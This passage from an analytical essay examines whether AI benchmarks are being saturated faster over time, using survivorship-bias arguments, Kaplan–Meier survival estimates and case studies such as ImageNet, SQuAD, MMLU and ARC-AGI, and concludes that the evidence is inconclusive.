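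The invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each benchmark appears in one paper a year until it saturates, so that a five-year benchmark gets five mentions and a one-year benchmark gets one. Someone who picks mentions at random from old papers will pick a five-year benchmark five times out of six and estimate the average lifetime at 4.3 years instead of three. If people remember only benchmarks that were in use for several years, the estimate rises to five.

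Switchboard really did last at least 16 years, whatever happened to its forgotten contemporaries. But it may not have been typical of them.

Fame also affects which newer benchmarks are charted. The Our World in Data series has twelve lines, equivalent to 0.3% of the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues counted in two fields. Even when they grouped benchmarks by task, only 583 of 947 tasks had results from three or more dates, so anyone who wants dated intervals has little choice but to use well-known tests.

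Selecting famous tests would create a trend in the intervals if the way tests become famous has changed. MNIST became famous through decades of use, while a new test can make the news because a model beat it within months. If famous tests had always been saturated faster than obscure ones by the same proportion, selecting them would not create a trend.

Akhtar and colleagues offer some reassurance on this point. They found no significant association between saturation and the number of company reports that used a benchmark (correlation 0.05, *p* = 0.73), or between saturation and citations once they accounted for age. But they acknowledge that their 60 benchmarks may overrepresent widely adopted ones, so these results provide little evidence about obscure tests.

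### One breakthrough can end several intervals

Suppose three equally hard tests come out in January 2022, January 2023 and July 2023, and a new kind of model beats all three in January 2024. The intervals are 24, 12 and 6 months. A single event ended all three intervals, but on a chart they look like a rapid decline in lifetimes.

Something similar happened after Google presented BERT, a language model, in October 2018. The best exact-match score on Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard was 74.3% at the end of that month, and by mid-November a system built on BERT had reached 82.4%. The first system to pass both human scores, on 20 March 2019, was also built on BERT (Synced, 2019, a news site covering AI in Asia). Every system that had scored above 82% by that date has BERT in its name.

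SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE have the two shortest intervals from 2016 to 2020, but they are closer to one observation than two, because systems of the same general type passed the human baseline on SQuAD 2.0 and then, three months later, on GLUE. SQuAD 1.1 is a more independent case, since systems had passed both of its human scores before BERT appeared.

The later benchmarks MMLU, MATH and GPQA Diamond show the same pattern. They came out over a period of 38 months, but models passed their human baselines in the 12 months from December 2023 to December 2024. Their intervals are 39, 38 and 13 months. GPQA Diamond's is shorter mostly because it was released later.

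This dependence is widespread. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, the best scores rise on all the tasks at once. Deveci and Ataman found that when a model improves on one benchmark, it generally improves on others that test the same type of reasoning. Ten benchmarks that saturate in two or three waves therefore provide much less evidence about a trend than ten independent ones.

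### Different subjects and different conditions

The three benchmarks from before 2016 test speech or image recognition. Most of the next group test language, and the newest include mathematics, science and abstract puzzles. Any difference in lifetime between the groups could therefore be due to their subjects.

Tests that involve pictures appear in all three periods, so they allow a rough comparison within one subject. ImageNet (2009) lasted five years and eight months, and VQA (2017) lasted two to four years. VCR (2018) had lasted at least five years when Stanford HAI stopped plotting it, and MMMU (2023) has lasted at least two years, measured against its higher human baseline. ImageNet lasted longer than VQA, but the four intervals show no steady decline.

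Test conditions have also changed. Giving models few or no worked examples delays saturation, while allowing tools or hundreds of attempts speeds it up.

Designers now also aim for much lower starting scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that the best models start between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites a suggestion by Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good. Harder tests can keep the time to saturation from shrinking even when models improve faster, so changes in design can hide a speed-up as well as create the appearance of one.

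### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers often have unfinished cases because some patients are still alive when a study ends. They usually handle these with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains step by step. Applied to benchmarks, the method estimates the share still unsaturated at each age. A benchmark that hasn't saturated counts until it was last observed and then leaves the calculation.

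At each age *t* at which a benchmark saturates, let *n* be the number of benchmarks still under observation and unsaturated just before that age, and *d* the number that saturate at it. The share still unsaturated is then

S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all saturation ages up to *t*

In the invented example, 50 of the 100 benchmarks from January 2024 saturate at one year, so the estimate falls to 1 − 50/100, or 50%. The other 50 are observed until the end of 2026 without saturating, so the estimate stays at 50%. For the 100 benchmarks from January 2020, the estimate also falls to 50% at one year, then to zero at five years. The two curves match over the period they both cover, which correctly shows no change.

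The eleven dated crossings aren't enough for this method, because they include only benchmarks that systems have beaten. The calculation below adds the five other benchmarks from the AI Index charts that have known release and crossing years or a known minimum interval. Saturation here means reaching human level. VQA and aNLI have only yearly dates, so the calculation uses the midpoint of each benchmark's possible range. For benchmarks that aren't yet saturated, it uses the shortest interval their dates allow. It measures MMMU against its higher baseline.

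| Released | Age in months | Benchmark | Under observation | Share still unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 68 | ImageNet | 3 | 2/3 = 67% |
| | about 290 | MNIST | 2 | 67% × 1/2 = 33% |
| | 295 | Switchboard | 1 | 0% |
| 2016 to 2020 | 9 | SQuAD 2.0 | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
| | 14 | GLUE | 7 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| | 19 | SQuAD 1.1 | 6 | 63% |
| | 20 | SuperGLUE | 5 | 50% |
| | about 24 | aNLI | 4 | 38% |
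| | about 36 | VQA | 3 | 25% |
| | 39 | MMLU | 2 | 13% |
| | 60, unfinished | VCR | 1 | 13% |
| After 2020 | 11 | ARC-AGI-2 | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| | 12, unfinished | OSWorld | 4 | 80% |
| | 13 | GPQA Diamond | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| | 25, unfinished | MMMU | 2 | 53% |
| | 38 | MATH | 1 | 0% |

The median lifetime is the age at which the share of benchmarks still unsaturated first reaches 50% or less. It is about 290 months for the oldest group, 20 for the middle one and 38 for the newest. The median now rises between the middle and newest groups, where it had appeared to fall from 19 months to 13.

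That rise is no more trustworthy than the drop, because the last figure depends on MATH alone. If we used MMMU's lower baseline, which a model passed in November 2025, the newest group's median would be between two and three years. If models passed OSWorld and the higher MMMU baseline soon after the last scores used here, the median would be between one year and a little over two years.

#### How little sixteen benchmarks can establish

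Greenwood's formula gives the standard error of a Kaplan–Meier estimate:

SE = S(*t*) × √(sum of *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)) over all saturation ages up to *t*)

For the newest group at two years, the sum is 1/(5 × 4) + 1/(3 × 2), or 0.217. The estimate is 53%, so its standard error is 0.53 × √0.217, or about 25 percentage points. The middle group's estimate is 38%, with a standard error of 17 points. The difference of about 16 points between the two estimates has a standard error of 30 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

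Even these margins are probably too narrow, because Greenwood's formula underestimates the variance in small samples, according to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends cutting off a curve once any group has fewer than five patients under observation. That rule would end the comparison of the two newer groups at month 11 and leave the oldest group off the plot entirely.

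By a standard sample-size formula, a study needs about 65 saturated benchmarks, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting that lifetimes have halved. The two newer groups contain ten saturated benchmarks in total.

The oldest group differs more clearly from the middle one. All three of the oldest benchmarks were still unbeaten after five years, compared with only one of the eight from 2016 to 2020. If lifetimes hadn't changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance in 4 of 165 cases, or 2.4%. But if MNIST was beaten within about a year, as one estimate of its human error rate implies, the probability rises to 15%. Both calculations wrongly assume that the benchmarks are independent and fairly chosen.

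The method's own assumptions cause trouble too. D'Arrigo and colleagues list three:

- A case must not leave observation for reasons connected with the outcome.
- Early and late entrants must have the same chances of survival, which is why the calculation needs separate groups to test for a trend.
- The dates of events must be exact. For ARC-AGI-2, only an upper limit of 11 months is known.

Companies' reporting habits break the first of these assumptions. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU or MATH-500 scores. The paper describes such gaps as often deliberate, but cautions that a company may also omit a benchmark because of cost or how it wants to present its model. If companies drop tests that models are about to beat, the estimate treats those tests as no closer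 to saturation than the rest, and so overstates their lifetimes. If companies instead drop tests on which their models do badly, the estimate understates them.

### Fast and slow tests since 2018

Several hard tests from 2025 and 2026 were saturated quickly, though they were meant to last. Models matched the average test-taker's score on ARC-AGI-2 within 11 months and reached 90% on FrontierMath Tier 4 within 14. ARC-AGI-3 was saturated within six months if the more favourable of its two set-ups counts. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the podcast's host says that FrontierMath's creators put a lot of effort into making it durable and that it seemed to be nearing saturation within one or two years, which he calls relatively good.

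The ARC-AGI puzzles are the best evidence that the intervals are still getting shorter, because they are similar tests released at different times. The first version dates from 2019. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, presumably that version, among the benchmarks that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. It has since come close to its ceiling, and in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 97.5% by Claude Opus 5. Models reached average human level on the second version less than a year after its release. Average human level and a near-ceiling score are different endpoints, and the second version came out after reasoning models had arrived, so part of the contrast may reflect that one breakthrough.

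But lifetimes of about a year are not new. SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE, both released in 2018, lasted nine and 14 months. *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* (Gradient Flow) describes SQuAD 2.0 as having a "shorter shelf life than its predecessor". SuperGLUE, however, outlasted GLUE, which it replaced. The tests that were saturated within a year in 2025 and 2026 were much harder than those of 2018. That is good evidence that models have improved, but it doesn't show that the typical new test lasts less time.

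Other recent tests have lasted longer. Models took more than three years to reach human level on each of MMLU and MATH. On WebArena, released in July 2023, they were still below the human baseline after two and a half years. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that GPQA had shown "remarkable staying power", although by then it was clearly saturated. In 2023, Contextual AI had already noticed that scores rose slightly less steeply on the language tests that followed SuperGLUE.

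SWE-bench Verified falls between these cases. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* cites an independent evaluation in which the best systems scored 96% to 97% by mid-2026, so top scores passed 90% within two years of the benchmark's release in August 2024. However, the benchmark's faulty tests should cap scores at about 84%, so some of the last points may come from memorised solutions. On two harder tests of software work, SWE-bench Pro and Frontier-Bench, the best model scores 43% to 64%.

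The snapshot of 60 benchmarks can't settle whether the intervals are getting shorter either. The older benchmarks in it have a higher saturation rate, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls suggestive but not evidence of a law of benchmark ageing.

### Three claims that need separate answers

Famous benchmarks probably last for less time now than they did in the 1990s and 2000s. Models took at least four years to reach human level on ImageNet and at least 16 on Switchboard, whichever definition one uses, while the median for 2016 to 2020 is 20 months. The size of the change is much less certain. ImageNet's usual interval is about three times that median, and Switchboard's is about 15 times. Both cover different subjects from most of the later tests, and survivorship bias probably exaggerates the contrast. For ordinary benchmarks, no one has collected enough old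 cases to tell whether the intervals have shortened. Better models, more researchers per benchmark, leaked test questions and changes in test design could all have contributed to any shortening.

The evidence doesn't settle whether benchmark lifetimes have kept shortening since about 2018. The quick saturations of 2025 and 2026 could mean that lifetimes are still falling, or that some tests have always fallen within a year and the slower ones from the same period are not yet saturated. The Kaplan–Meier medians rise, fall or barely change depending on how one treats two or three benchmarks. Benchmarks from 2025 won't have been out as long as MMLU has now until 2031, so an earlier answer would require a much longer list of benchmarks, including those not yet saturated.

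**Lifetimes have not shortened at a steady rate.** For benchmarks released from 2016 onwards, the dated intervals are, in order of release, 19, 14, 9, 20, 39, 38, 13 and at most 11 months. A steady decline from Switchboard's 295 months to GPQA Diamond's 13 would mean that lifetimes halve about every seven years. That rate gives 20 months for SuperGLUE, which is correct, and 54 for ImageNet, which is fairly close to the usual figure of 68. But it gives 22 months for SQuAD 2.0, which lasted nine, and 18 for MMLU, which lasted 39.
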